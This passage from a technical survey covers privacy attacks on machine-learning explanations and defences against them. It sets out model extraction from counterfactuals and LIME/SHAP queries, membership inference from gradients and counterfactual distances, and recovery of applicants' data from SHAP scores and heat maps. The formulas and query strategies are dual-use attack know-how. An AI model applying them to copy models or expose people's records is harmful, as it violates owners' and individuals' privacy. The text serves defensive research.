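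The more exact a counterfactual is, the more it gives away. When the hypothetical lender refuses an applicant, the label shows only that the applicant is on the wrong side of the boundary. The nearest counterfactual also shows how far away the boundary is and in which direction. For the applicant with two missed payments, the unrounded counterfactual was €121 more income, €121 less debt and 0.97 fewer missed payments. With money in thousands of euros, these changes are in the ratio 1 : −1 : −8, the same as the lender's weights of 0.05, −0.05 and −0.4. The counterfactual also lies on the boundary, so it reveals the cut-off, and a rival who received those three numbers could predict every decision the lender makes.

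The letter a sensible lender would send reveals much less. It shows that having one missed payment instead of two would change the decision for this applicant, but not how much weight the lender gives to income or debt. So for this simple model, Wachter and colleagues' argument holds for the rounded advice but not for the software's exact output.

Copying a model with a curved boundary takes more than one counterfactual. *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations* (Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs, 2020) was the first study of copying models this way. The attacker asks for decisions and counterfactuals, then trains a copy on the records it submitted and the counterfactuals it received. Each query provides two training examples, one on each side of the boundary.

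The attack was tested on neural networks for three tasks. The best-known task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year from their record in Adult, a dataset from the 1994 US census. Fidelity after 1,000 queries depended mainly on what the attacker knew about the people in the training data.

| Attacker's knowledge of the data | Fidelity on Adult after 1,000 queries |
|---|---|
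| Had records from the same population | 94.2–94.9% |
| Knew how common each value of each feature was | 92.6–93.5% |
| Knew only which values were possible | 83.7–85.8% |

The ranges cover attackers who knew the network's design and attackers who didn't, and knowing it made no significant difference. Whether the explanation software used the training data didn't matter much either. Fidelity improved further when the service returned three, five or seven different counterfactuals for each query. Having several counterfactuals helps customers because they can choose the change they find easiest, but each one also reveals another point near the boundary.

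A fidelity of 93% from 1,000 queries is a solid result, but it's less clear how much the counterfactuals contributed. For comparison, Aïvodji and colleagues trained a copy on 8,059 decisions without counterfactuals, and it had a fidelity of only 81.28% and an accuracy of 76.06%. About 76% of the people in Adult earn $50,000 or less, so a program that put everyone in that group would be just as accurate. The comparison copy had probably learned to do little more than that. Similarly, the comparison copy for predicting credit card defaults was 77.86% accurate, on data in which about 78% of people don't default.

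If so, the comparison greatly overstates what counterfactuals add. The result for the least-informed attacker would also look weak, since a fidelity of 84–86% would be only a few points better than giving everyone the same answer. On the third task, predicting reoffending, the comparison copy's fidelity rose from 71% to 85% when the researchers picked the best of several network designs, so training choices alone could account for a large gap.

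### Copies that put the boundary in the wrong place

Wang, Qian and Miao (2022), in *DualCF*, found a flaw in the attack. Suppose a lender refuses anyone with more than €20,000 of debt, and an applicant who owes €60,000 receives the counterfactual €19,900. These two points show only that the limit is somewhere between them, and a copy trained on them tends to put it near the middle, at about €40,000. This happens because training treats the counterfactual as an ordinary example, even though it is almost exactly on the true boundary. Wang and colleagues call this error decision boundary shift.

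Their solution is to ask for the counterfactual of the counterfactual as well. In the example this might be €20,100, and the midpoint between €19,900 and €20,100 is the true limit. They proved that one such pair is enough to build a copy of a linear model that always agrees with the original. They couldn't extend the proof to nonlinear models, so the evidence for those comes from experiments.

The experiments used two artificial datasets and three real ones, on credit, home loans and house prices, with 100 runs for each number of queries. Attacks using counterfactuals produced better copies than those using decisions alone. DualCF did best when queries were few, and its results varied less between runs. The differences between the methods shrank as the number of queries grew, because enough decisions alone eventually produce a good copy too, so counterfactuals, like gradients, mainly reduced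 the number of queries needed.

DualCF calls the explanation service twice for each starting record, so counting only starting records understates the number of calls. It also needs a service that explains favourable decisions. After learning how to get a loan, the attacker has to ask how someone who qualifies could lose it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this is an uncommon request, and a lender that explains only its refusals would not answer it.

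*Model Reconstruction Using Counterfactual Explanations* (Dissanayake and Dutta, 2024) takes another approach to the shift, treating counterfactuals differently from ordinary records when training the copy. This improved fidelity on several datasets. The paper also proves guarantees for models whose output can't change too abruptly, a condition that excludes decision trees.

### Exact copies of linear models and decision trees

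Training usually gives an approximate copy. For some kinds of model, counterfactuals are enough to recover the decisions exactly. Otto and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries*, studied this for linear classifiers, whose boundary is the set of points where ⟨a, x⟩ − b = 0. They distinguish three things that an attacker might ask for:

- A factual query returns the decision for x.
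- A counterfactual query returns the point nearest to x on the other side of the boundary.
- A robust counterfactual query returns the nearest point that has a whole ball of some fixed size around it on the other side.

An applicant who follows an ordinary counterfactual exactly ends up right on the decision boundary, where a tiny change in their circumstances could get them refused again. Robust counterfactuals add a margin of safety to reduce this risk. According to Oksuz and colleagues, Otto and colleagues derived conditions for recovering a model's exact parameters from a small number of well-chosen queries, provided the service answers each one exactly.

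Decision trees are harder to copy because their boundaries have corners. A tree tests one feature at a time, for example whether the applicant's debt is above €12,000, and these tests divide the possible inputs into boxes. A nearest counterfactual lies just across the edge of a box, so it reveals the exact threshold used in one of the tests.

Khouna, Ferry and Vidal (2025), in *From Counterfactuals to Trees*, proved that nearest counterfactuals are enough to copy the decisions of any such tree perfectly. The same is true of random forests, since a single large tree can represent all of a forest's decisions. Their attacker repeatedly asks for the nearest counterfactual within a chosen region. If the region contains none, every input there must get the same decision, so the attacker knows that this part of the copy is complete.

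The worst-case number of queries can be very large, because it grows with the product of the number of thresholds on each feature. By the paper's formula, a tree with ten thresholds on each of two features could take 241 queries, whereas someone who already knew the tree could confirm it with 41. With three such features, the figures are 2,661 and 61. Khouna and colleagues also proved that no attack that works by repeatedly dividing up the inputs can guarantee a better ratio between these two numbers.

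Trees trained on real data were much easier to copy. The attack reproduced them exactly with orders of magnitude fewer queries than PathFinding, an older method that doesn't use counterfactuals but needs the service to reveal where in the tree each input ends up. For random forests, the number of queries grew more slowly than the size of the forest, apparently because the trees in a large forest share much of the same information. The forest experiments used only one dataset, with five features.

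This attack requires a service that always finds the nearest counterfactual, returns it without rounding, and lets the attacker choose where to search. Some customers might reasonably want to restrict the search, for instance to rule out changes they can't make, but a refusal letter doesn't include that option. The proof shows that exact answers of this kind would reveal a decision tree completely, but it doesn't establish how much an attacker could learn from a few hundred ordinary letters.

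Exact counterfactuals can even hinder less precise attacks. Khouna and colleagues ran the two earlier training-based attacks, those of Aïvodji and colleagues and Wang and colleagues, and got higher-fidelity copies with approximate counterfactuals than with the nearest ones. They suggest that approximate counterfactuals make better training examples because they are more varied and don't all lie right next to the boundary.

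### LIME and SHAP as a guide to the next query

An attacker can use LIME and SHAP explanations to choose queries, since they indicate which features are worth changing, even though they don't return a model's parameters or a point on its boundary. *AUTOLYCUS* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2024), by the three researchers who later wrote the 2026 survey, tested this on fairly simple models of tabular data, including decision trees and logistic regression. The attacker started with one to five records from each category, used the explanations to decide which features to alter, and trained a copy on the model's answers.

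The paper sets its results beside those of older attacks that did without explanations.

| Model | Fidelity and queries with explanations | Queries in an older attack, for an exact copy |
|---|---|---|
| Iris flowers, decision tree | 100%, 10 queries | 246 |
| Iris flowers, logistic regression | 100%, 100 queries | 644 |
| Adult, logistic regression | 99.8%, 1,000 queries | 1,485 |
| Adult, decision tree | 93.7%, 1,000 queries | 18,323 |

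The copies compared in the bottom row differ in quality, so the 18-fold difference in queries is not a like-for-like comparison. The older attack explored the tree until the copy was exact, and the last few per cent may well take the most queries. The figures for the older attacks also come from other papers and rest on different assumptions. For instance, the attack on decision trees needed to know which leaf each input reached.

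No earlier count existed of the queries the older method needed to copy a logistic regression model trained on breast cancer records. *AUTOLYCUS* guessed that it would need between 644 and 1,485, and claimed to need at least 6.4 times fewer. Oksuz and colleagues withdrew the comparison in their survey two years later, noting that no ratio can be established without a count for that dataset.

The researchers' control was a copy trained on the starting records without any queries. Comparing it with the full attack shows the combined effect of the queries and explanations. To isolate the effect of the explanations, they would have needed an attacker who sent just as many queries but saw only the decisions. On the breast cancer data, a few real records were enough to train a reasonable copy without any queries.

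LIME generally helped the attacker more than SHAP. LIME returned ranges of values within which a feature pushed the decision one way or the other. SHAP returned only scores, so the attacker knew which features mattered but not which way to change them. The number of features altered also made a difference. In the Adult logistic regression, fidelity never got above 77% when the attacker changed only the most important feature, but it reached 95% after 1,000 queries when the attacker changed the top five.

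The attack had trouble with complex trees, because explanations of the records it tried didn't lead it to rarely used branches. Against a neural network that classified mushrooms, extra queries with LIME didn't clearly improve the results. *AUTOLYCUS* suggests that LIME and SHAP may have been inconsistent around the network's more complicated boundary.

The method failed completely on images. LIME and SHAP scored every pixel separately, and the scores were too similar for the attacker to tell what to change. Explanations of larger regions of a picture might have worked better, but the researchers didn't test them.

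Pixel-level scores were useless here, while pixel-level gradients worked well for Milli and colleagues, because the attacks used them differently. Milli and colleagues trained the copy to match all 784 values of each gradient at once, so even small values contributed. AUTOLYCUS used explanations only to choose new queries, by picking the top few features to alter and, with LIME, the values to give them. An explanation that doesn't help one attack may therefore still contain a lot of information that another can use.

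### Why the counts can't be ranked

Taken at face value, the query counts in these papers range from ten to millions.

| Study | What each query returned | Data the attacker started with | Result | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milli and colleagues | Output and gradient | Real images of digits | 95% accuracy on digits | 10 |
| *AUTOLYCUS* | Category and SHAP scores | Five records per category | 99.2% fidelity on breast cancer records | 100 |
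| Aïvodji and colleagues | Category and counterfactual | How common each feature's values were | About 93% fidelity on Adult | 1,000 |
| Miura and colleagues | Probabilities and gradient | None | 81.13% accuracy on photographs | 2.5 million |

The query counts can't be compared directly as measures of safety, because the models, the tasks and the attackers' starting data differed. The information returned by each query also varied, from a category and a few scores to a full gradient. Copying took 1,000 queries with counterfactuals and 10 with gradients, but that doesn't make counterfactuals 100 times safer. The attack in the bottom row took 2.5 million queries largely because the attacker had no starting data.

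The results column also mixes fidelity with accuracy, which is the share of answers that are correct. If a lender's model and its copy each get 85% of yes-or-no decisions right, they could agree on anywhere from 70% to 100% of cases, depending on how many mistakes they share. An attacker who wants to sell a rival service needs accuracy, while one who wants to practise evading the original needs fidelity, including on cases the original gets wrong.

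Fidelity depends on which inputs the researchers use to measure it. If most applicants have debts below €20,000, a copy could have nearly perfect fidelity on typical applications and still fail to match the lender's model on larger debts. Khouna and colleagues therefore also tested their copies on 3,000 inputs spread evenly over the range of possible inputs. Oksuz and colleagues consider this the better test for claims of recovering the whole function. When one answer is much more common than the other, as in Adult, it also helps to know the fidelity of a copy that always gives the common answer.

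Comparisons within one study avoid most of these problems, so the eightfold reduction in queries in MEGEX and the 10- to 1,000-fold reductions in Milli and colleagues' experiments are more informative than the raw counts. These ratios still depend on the level of copy accuracy the researchers choose for the comparison. Oksuz and colleagues recommend plotting the copy's fidelity against the number of queries, with and without explanations. Wang and colleagues published such curves, which show that explanations clearly help an attacker with few queries but help much less when the attacker has many.

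## Explanations that expose training records and users' inputs

Copying a model harms its owner, but an explanation that leaks personal data can harm someone whose record was used to train the model or someone the model later assesses. Suppose the hypothetical lender trained its model on the records of 10,000 past customers. An outsider might use the lender's explanations to work out that a particular person was one of those customers. An outsider who got hold of a new applicant's refusal letter might also work out the applicant's income and debts from it, even though the model was never trained on that applicant's record.

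The outsider starts with the record in membership inference, but with only the explanation in the case of the stolen letter.

### Smaller gradients for training records

Training tends to push a model's decision boundary away from its training records. Far from the boundary, changing any one feature slightly has little effect on the output, so all the values in the input gradient are close to zero. Near the boundary, some features affect the output strongly and others hardly at all, so the values are larger and more spread out.

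Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019), in *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, turned this difference into an attack. For an explanation φ made up of n numbers with mean μ, they measured the spread as

Var(φ) = (φ₁ − μ)² + … + (φₙ − μ)²

and guessed that a record was a member of the training data if the spread was below some threshold. In an invented example, a record with the gradient (0.02, −0.01, 0.02) has a spread of 0.0006, and one with the gradient (0.6, −0.3, 0.3) has a spread of 0.42. The first is more likely to be a member. To choose the threshold, the attacker trains shadow models, which are imitations of the target trained on similar data, and checks what spread their members have.

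The researchers tested the attack on six datasets, with equal numbers of members and non-members. The attack worked on Texas hospital stays (6,170 features) and shopping histories (600 features). Both models had overfitted, meaning that they did much better on their training records than on new ones. The hospital model classified 98% of its training records correctly but only 52% of new records. On census records and the records of diabetic patients, where the models had overfitted little or not at all, the attack did no better than guessing.

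The attack also failed on two photo datasets, even though both models had overfitted badly. Gradients varied so much between photos that a single threshold couldn't separate members from non-members.

Tests on artificial data suggest that the number of features matters too. With up to about 100 features, gradient size had almost no relation to whether a record was in the training data, but with 1,000 or more the relation was clear. A lender that asks applicants a dozen questions is probably at little risk from this attack.

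Even where the attack worked, the gradients didn't always add anything. An attacker who knew the model's loss, a measure of how wrong its prediction is for the record's true label, did about as well without the gradient as with it. Attackers who didn't know the true label could do nearly as well with the model's scores alone, so they had little need for the gradient either. The gradient matters most when a service returns only a category and an explanation, because the attacker then has no scores to use.

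### Why average accuracy can hide a leak

Müssener, Suntaxi and colleagues (2026) report a best accuracy of 60% for the gradient attack, compared with 50% for guessing, in *On the antagonism of explainability and privacy*. It is hard to tell from that figure alone how much harm the attack could do.

Two hypothetical attacks target 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members. The broad attack classifies 60% of each group correctly, but the attacker can't tell which answers are correct. The narrow attack identifies 50 members with certainty and guesses at random about the rest.

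| | Accuracy | AUC | Members found at a 1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad attack | 60% | 0.60 | 1.5% |
| Narrow attack | 51.25% | 0.525 | about 6% |

AUC ("area under the curve") is the probability that an attack gives a randomly chosen member a higher score than a randomly chosen non-member, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1. Like accuracy, AUC averages over all members and non-members.

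The last column shows how many members the attacker can find while wrongly naming only 1% of non-members, which here means ten people. Random guessing would find 1% of members. The broad attack names 600 members and 400 non-members, so to get down to ten mistakes the attacker has to discard 39 of every 40 names, which leaves only 15 members. The narrow attack starts with 50 correct names, and random guessing adds about ten more before the attacker reaches ten mistakes. The narrow attack scores lower on accuracy and AUC, but it is much worse for the 50 people it identifies.

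In *Explaining the Model, Protecting Your Data* (2024), Huang, Pawelczyk and Lakkaraju began with the single threshold of Shokri and colleagues, then replaced it with a separate standard for each picture. They set that standard by training shadow models with and without the picture and comparing the spread of the explanation in the two cases. For one type of gradient explanation on the CIFAR-10 photographs, this change raised AUC only from 0.559 to 0.613, but it raised the share of training pictures identified at a 1% false-positive rate from 1.1% to 12.0%.

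This kind of attack can therefore work on photographs, at least for the fine-tuned image models that Huang and colleagues used. Their best version measured the overall size of the explanation instead of its spread, and found 15.6% of members. A comparable attack using the loss found 9.5%. An attacker who had both could ignore the loss, so the explanations added at least 6 percentage points in this setting. Results varied widely with the data: with the same type of explanation, the best version found about 31% of members on food photographs but only 2.7% on traffic signs.

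### Distance to the counterfactual

The nearest counterfactual reveals a record's distance from the decision boundary more directly than a gradient does. Training pushes the boundary away from training records, so a customer who would need an unusually large change to get a different decision is more likely to have been in the training data.

*On the Privacy Risks of Algorithmic Recourse* (Pawelczyk, Lakkaraju and Neel, 2022) presents two attacks that use the distance between a person's record and its counterfactual to infer whether the record was in the training data. The simpler attack applies a single distance threshold to everybody. The other uses shadow models to estimate how far away each person's counterfactual would normally be if the model had not been trained on their record, then checks whether the actual distance is unusually large. Both attacks need only one counterfactual per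 person, without the model's score or the person's true outcome. They apply only to people who received an unfavourable decision, because nobody else gets a counterfactual.

The results ranged from a clear leak to almost none. Oksuz and colleagues single out the attack on HELOC, a dataset of home-equity credit applications, using counterfactuals from a method designed to suggest realistic changes. In that setting, the second attack had an AUC of 0.679 and identified 5.13% of members at a 1% false-positive rate. In several settings on census and diabetes data, the attacks performed close to chance. As with gradients, the attacks worked best when the model had overfitted and the data had many features.

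How much an attacker learns from the HELOC result depends on what share of the people they test are members. If half are members, about five in six of the people the attack flags are members. If only 100 out of 10,000 are members, the attack flags about five of them along with 99 non-members. This is one reason researchers increasingly report results at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

*Explanations Leak* (2026) measures more directly how much counterfactuals contribute. Oksuz and colleagues report that adding them to a membership attack on recordings of brain activity raised its accuracy from 58% to 77%. That is a large gain, but average accuracy doesn't show how many people the attacker could identify with confidence.

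### High scores with and without explanations

Liu and colleagues reported much higher figures in 2024. Their attack uses an explanation to rank the parts of a picture by importance, alters the most or least important parts, and records how the model's confidence falls. Confidence falls differently for pictures the model trained on than for other pictures. In a representative test on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs of 100 kinds of object, the attack's AUC was between 0.915 and 0.931 for seven explanation methods. It identified 2.2–3.7% of the training pictures at a 0.1% false-positive rate.

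Much of this success didn't depend on the explanations. The researchers also beat older attacks with a version that used no explanations and simply altered segments of each picture. Querying the model about many altered versions of a picture is apparently revealing in itself. Consistent with this, methods as different as LIME and Grad-CAM (which highlights regions using a network's internal activations) led to nearly the same AUC.

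In *DeepLeak*, Ben Hmida, Sbeih and colleagues (2026) measured what explanations reveal by themselves by giving the attacker nothing else. They tested 15 explanation methods at their default settings on three image datasets. The results varied widely, as the figures for four of the methods show.

| Explanation method | Members found at a 0.1% false-positive rate: CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Traffic signs |
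|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors | 45.4% | 43.3% | 80.8% |
| Deconvolution | 16.1% | 48.5% | 5.8% |
| Integrated Gradients | 4.9% | 16.4% | 43.5% |
| Occlusion | 1.1% | 0.6% | 0.5% |

Anchors and Occlusion both work by altering the input and observing the model's response, yet Anchors leaked far more. Anchors returns a small set of image parts that are enough to fix the decision, while Occlusion covers one region at a time and reports how far the model's score drops. Ben Hmida and colleagues conclude that three properties drive leakage:

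- sparsity, where a few features receive nearly all the importance,
- outliers, where a few gradient values are extreme, and
- sensitivity, where a slight change to the input changes the explanation a lot.

The paper also calls gradient-based methods the most vulnerable, but its own figures for Anchors contradict this. Oksuz and colleagues think the more useful lesson is that these properties predict leakage better than the type of method does.

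Ben Hmida and colleagues also identified about 10% of training-set members on CIFAR-10 with each of LIME and SmoothGrad, both of which query the model on altered inputs. This result counts against a conjecture by Shokri and colleagues that such methods aren't vulnerable to membership inference, which they made after finding that LIME and SmoothGrad gave attackers no advantage over guessing.

These percentages are best read as a worst case. When Ben Hmida and colleagues trained their attack in the usual way, it found at most 0.52% of CIFAR-10 members with any of the seven methods they tried. It became much stronger when the shadow model's non-members came from a different kind of data, so some of its success may come from detecting differences between sets of pictures rather than membership. The attacker also had part of the target's own training data, and the researchers reported the best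 of 20 runs. With a shadow model trained on entirely separate data, the attack still found 0.9% to 9.0% of members, depending on the explanation method.

### Explanations that contain other people's records

Some explanations show training records outright. Software that produces counterfactuals can pick them from the training data so that the suggestions are realistic. If a lender did this, a refusal letter would describe an actual customer who got a loan, including that person's income and debts. Müssener and colleagues showed that repeated requests to software configured this way return one real record after another. The records it never returned were those far from anyone with the opposite decision.

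Influence functions, which explain a prediction by listing the training records that most affected it, can also expose those records. Shokri and colleagues requested the five most influential records for the model's prediction on each training record. The list included the record itself for 21% of census records, 24% of pictures of dogs and fish, and 63% of hospital records. Because the lists contain only training records, an attacker who finds a record in one can be certain it was used in training.

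Unusual records were often more exposed. Birds made up 0.6% of the animal pictures, but the explanations revealed 84% of the bird pictures. The pattern was less consistent for people. In the census data, the explanations revealed Asian and Pacific Islander people about twice as often as average and Black people somewhat less often. Explanations meant to protect minorities from unfair decisions could expose minorities' data more than other people's, but the groups are small and Shokri and colleagues call the findings preliminary.

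The researchers also recovered 1,790 of the 1,800 training records for the animal pictures by choosing queries to avoid records they had already seen. These records were the processed numbers that the model learned from, not the photographs. The same method recovered only 4–5% of the census and hospital records, which have far fewer features.

### Published plots and simplified models

A global explanation can expose training records even to people who have no access to an explanation service. Individual conditional expectation plots, for example, have one curve for each training record. A hospital could publish a plot of how each patient's predicted risk of heart disease would change if they were older or younger, and similar plots for blood pressure and every other feature.

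Müssener and colleagues recovered complete records from such plots. A patient's age curve passes through the model's real prediction for them at their real age, and their blood-pressure curve passes through the same prediction at their real blood pressure. If no other point on the patient's curves has that value, an attacker can read off all the patient's features from where the curves reach it. The method recovered a large share of the records from neural networks, which give nearly every patient a different prediction, but few from random forests. It recovered none from decision trees, which predicted only 0 or 1 in these tests.

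The attack assumes that the attacker has exact values and can tell which curves belong to the same patient. A printed chart with hundreds of overlapping lines would reveal much less than the data file behind it.

A simplified model can leak more about membership in the training data than the model it explains, even though it has no curves for individuals. Naretto and colleagues found this in global surrogates such as decision trees. Allana and colleagues report that membership inference succeeded more often against these surrogates than against the original models, and more often still when the original had overfitted.

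A likely reason is that a detailed tree can have branches that fit only a few training records. Anyone who has downloaded the surrogate can test as many records on it as they like, and limiting queries to the original model won't stop them.

Researchers knew the danger of publishing summaries of personal data well before they studied the privacy risks of explanations. Shokri and colleagues cite a 2008 study in which Homer and colleagues showed that aggregated genetic data could reveal whether it included a particular person's DNA.

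### An applicant's data in a SHAP report

The second kind of victim is the person the explained decision is about. The lender explained its refusal with SHAP scores of −0.5 for income, −0.6 for missed payments and −0.1 for debt. Suppose the applicant posts these scores online but keeps the application private.

For a linear model like the lender's, each exact score φᵢ is the feature's weight wᵢ multiplied by the difference between the applicant's value xᵢ and the average x̄ᵢ. A reader who knows the weights and averages can turn this around:

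xᵢ = x̄ᵢ + φᵢ / wᵢ

The average income is €40,000 and the weight is 0.05 per €1,000, so the applicant's income is 40 + (−0.5 / 0.05) = 30, or €30,000. The same calculation gives the other two entries in the application, two missed payments and €12,000 of debt. Someone who didn't know the weights and averages could learn them from explanations of their own applications, because each feature's score changes linearly with its value.

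Toma and Kikuchi proved that this kind of recovery is exact for linear regression with exact SHAP values. In their experiments with nonlinear models and approximate values, the errors varied with the model and the method used to search for the input.

Luo and colleagues showed that the problem extends to commercial software. They tested explanation services from Google, Microsoft and IBM, using neural networks, support vector machines and two kinds of tree-based model. The attacker submits their own records to learn how inputs relate to SHAP scores, then uses that relationship to infer another customer's inputs from their report. Luo and colleagues tested the attack with and without access to data similar to the customers'.

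They recovered important features more reliably than unimportant ones, and the lender's formula suggests why. If a letter rounds scores to one decimal place, a score of −0.5 could be anything from −0.55 to −0.45, which leaves a range of €2,000 for the applicant's income. If income had a tenth of the weight, the same rounding would leave a range of €20,000. The facts that matter most to a decision are therefore the easiest to recover, and in lending or medicine they may well be the most private.

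Neural networks were generally the most vulnerable. Models made of decision trees may have had some protection because they treat all incomes between two thresholds alike, so their explanations can't show where in that range an income falls.

Explanations contribute more to the leak here than in many of the membership attacks. Without the SHAP scores, the applicant's letter would reveal little beyond the refusal. Differential privacy in training, which limits how much any single training record can affect a model, would not protect this applicant, because the model never trained on the application.

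### Pictures rebuilt from heat maps

Explanations of an image classifier's output can reveal the picture being classified. Many are heat maps with the same layout as the picture, so they show roughly where a face or an object is, and sometimes its shape.

Zhao and colleagues trained neural networks on a separate set of images to reconstruct a picture from its saliency map and the model's prediction. The reconstructions were closer to the originals than those made from predictions alone, especially when the network's design preserved the map's spatial layout. Using maps for several possible categories instead of just one improved the reconstructions further.

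Zhao and colleagues assume that the attacker gets another person's prediction and heat map from a hacked database, an intercepted message or a post on social media. They also tested a model that offered no explanations, and the attacker could still improve the reconstruction by generating a substitute map from the model's prediction.

An explanation method that reveals little about training records may still expose users' inputs. In *DeepLeak*, Grad-CAM was among the methods that revealed least about training-set membership on CIFAR-10. But Ben Hmida and colleagues note that Zhao and colleagues recovered more of users' inputs from heat maps based on a network's activations, the kind Grad-CAM produces, than from gradients.

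The harm from a reconstructed image is hard to express as a single number. Standard measures of image similarity compare pixels or local patterns, so a reconstruction can score well because it has the right background, even if the face is unrecognisable. A blurry face with a low score may still identify someone. Oksuz and colleagues therefore recommend also testing whether the reconstruction reveals the person's identity or some other private fact.

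### Attributes withheld from the model

If a lender leaves race and sex out of its model to avoid discrimination, the model's explanations can still reveal them. Duddu and Boutet trained classifiers to guess such attributes from feature attributions, using four datasets and four kinds of model. The classifiers worked even when the attribute was in neither the model's input nor its training data.

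This is possible because other features are correlated with the missing one. If men and women in the data tend to have different occupations and working hours, the scores for those features will differ between the two groups. Explanations alone gave better guesses than predictions alone. Combining the two didn't consistently improve the guesses and sometimes made them worse, so in these tests most of the useful information was in the explanation.

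Accuracy figures for such guesses need a baseline. In the census data that Shokri and colleagues used, 86% of people are white, so always guessing "white" would be right 86% of the time and reveal nothing about anyone. Oksuz and colleagues also want a comparison with guesses based directly on the correlated features. An attacker who has the whole application can already guess the applicant's sex from their occupation and hours, so the explanation may add little. The leak is more serious when the attacker has only the explanation.

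## Defences and what each one leaves open

The hypothetical lender has three things to protect: its model, the records of past customers, and the data in each new application. A defence that protects one may do nothing for the others. Whether a defence works also depends on how an attacker gets the explanation, since limiting queries doesn't help against a thief who already has the letter containing it. Oksuz and colleagues therefore consider "privacy-preserving" too broad a label for any defence that doesn't specify what it protects and against which route of attack.

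### Training records

The strongest general protection for training records is differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one record can affect the result of a computation. Let D and D′ be two sets of training data that differ by one record, and let M be a training method with some randomness in it. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

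Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

A smaller ε means stronger protection, and δ is a small allowance for failure. Developers usually cap each record's influence on every training step and then add random noise.

Anything computed only from a differentially private model has the same privacy guarantee as the model. Anyone who had the model could compute its gradients or counterfactuals themselves, so these can't reveal more about who was in the training data than the model already does. The lender could send out any number of such explanations without weakening the guarantee.

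The guarantee doesn't cover explanations if the software that produces them uses the private records again. Patel, Shokri and Zick (2020), in *Model Explanations with Differential Privacy*, note that such software often uses a reference dataset, which may be part of the training data. They designed explanations that protect this dataset too, by adding noise while fitting a simple model around each input. Each explanation uses up part of a privacy budget, a cap on the total ε. By the simplest accounting, 100 explanations at ε = 0.1 each give a total of 10, though more careful accounting gives a lower total.

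Their software saves privacy budget by reusing earlier explanations for similar inputs. When the budget runs out, it generates new explanations from the earlier ones alone, without using the private records, which makes the new ones less accurate. Smaller reference datasets also need more noise. By the paper's formula, a lender with 10,000 records would need about 150 times as much as the researchers needed for their 1.5 million census records.

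The strength of a differential privacy guarantee depends on ε. The definition limits the share of training-set members an attacker can correctly identify to e^ε times the attacker's false-positive rate, plus δ. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, ε = 1 limits the attacker to about 0.27% of members. With ε = 8, this limit is nearly 300%, so it doesn't restrict the attacker at all.

Small values of ε can make a model much less accurate, however. Patel and colleagues trained networks to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. The ordinary network was 83.6% accurate, while the private ones were 81% accurate at ε = 10, 74% at ε = 2 and 52% at ε = 0.5, barely better than chance. In a similar test on faces, the explanations at ε = 0.5 scattered importance at random over the picture, which may have accurately reflected a model that was guessing.

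Private training can work well in practice even when ε is too large to give a useful formal limit. Ben Hmida and colleagues trained image models with ε between 8 and 10, which reduced model performance by 2.5–10%. At a 0.1% false-positive rate, their attack on SmoothGrad explanations then found 0.19% of CIFAR-10 members, down from 10.38%. But with Anchors it still found 41.8%, down from 45.4%, and on CIFAR-100 the figure rose from 43.3% to 62.3%, which the formal limit allows.

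How much differential privacy reduces accuracy also depends on how much the model has to learn from private data. Huang and colleagues started with image models already trained by other developers and used differential privacy only while adapting them to a new task. This greatly weakened their membership attacks and kept accuracy high, probably because the models had already learned most of what the task required. The privacy guarantee covers only the records used in the adaptation.

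Private training has had mixed effects on explanation quality. Liu and colleagues found that it could badly damage both classification and explanations. *Explanations Leak* combined private training with active learning, which selects the most informative records for training, and found that explanations didn't necessarily get worse.

### Clipping, masking and noise

A lender that doesn't want to retrain its model can alter the explanations instead. Ben Hmida and colleagues did this for the 15 explanation methods whose leakage they had measured. For five of them, the software

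- clipped extreme scores to a fixed range,
- masked weak scores by setting them to zero, and
- added random noise.

The other ten have adjustable settings, such as the size of the patch that Occlusion covers, so the researchers searched for settings that leaked less. Overall, these changes reduced membership leakage by 46.5–95% and usefulness by at most 3.3% on average. Some methods still leaked a good deal. The attack found 15.9% of traffic-sign members from Integrated Gradients, down from 43.5%, and 20.0% of CIFAR-100 members from Anchors, down from 43.3%.

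The usefulness figure is less reassuring than it sounds because the researchers measured only stability, meaning how little an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. An explanation of all zeros would get a perfect score. On traffic signs, masking alone made saliency maps 114% more sensitive to small changes, while all three steps together made them 89% less sensitive. They attribute such improvements to the added noise, which is unlikely to have made the maps more informative. The researchers also tuned the defence against their own attack and offer no formal guarantee, so a different attack might reveal more.

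Protecting a model's predictions isn't enough if its explanations still leak information. MemGuard, an older defence, alters the model's confidence scores to confuse membership attacks. According to a survey by Oksuz and colleagues, Liu and colleagues' explanation-assisted attack still reached an AUC of 0.872–0.885 against it. Oksuz and colleagues attribute this to the unprotected explanations, but these may be only part of the reason, since the attack also did well without explanations. A fair test would run that version against MemGuard too.

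A newer defence, *TIER* (2026), targets attacks like Liu and colleagues'. It adds a penalty during training that makes the predictions change in similar ways for members and non-members. In tests on five datasets and seven explanation methods, it made the attacks less successful and largely preserved the model's accuracy and the fidelity of its explanations. Unlike differential privacy, such a penalty puts no limit on what another attack could find.

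### The model

Differential privacy doesn't keep a model secret. Training with it might change the lender's weight for income from 0.05 to 0.048, but a gradient would then reveal 0.048, so a rival could copy the new model as easily as the original.

Adding noise to each gradient would make copying harder, but an attacker can reduce independent noise by repeating a query and averaging the answers. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.02. An applicant who asks once might see a weight of 0.03 or 0.07 instead of 0.05. The average of n answers has a standard deviation of 0.02 / √n, so after 100 answers it is 0.002 and the average is probably very close to 0.05. A service can prevent this by choosing the noise once and returning the same altered answer every time. Oksuz and colleagues note that researchers often test defences against an attacker who doesn't adapt to them, which can hide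 this weakness.

Even a visible change to an explanation may do little to stop someone from copying the model. In a data-free attack by Yan and colleagues, a simple perturbation of the explanations changed the copy's accuracy by only 0.49 percentage points on pictures of house numbers and 0.65 on CIFAR-10, apparently because enough of the explanations' structure remained for the copy to learn from.

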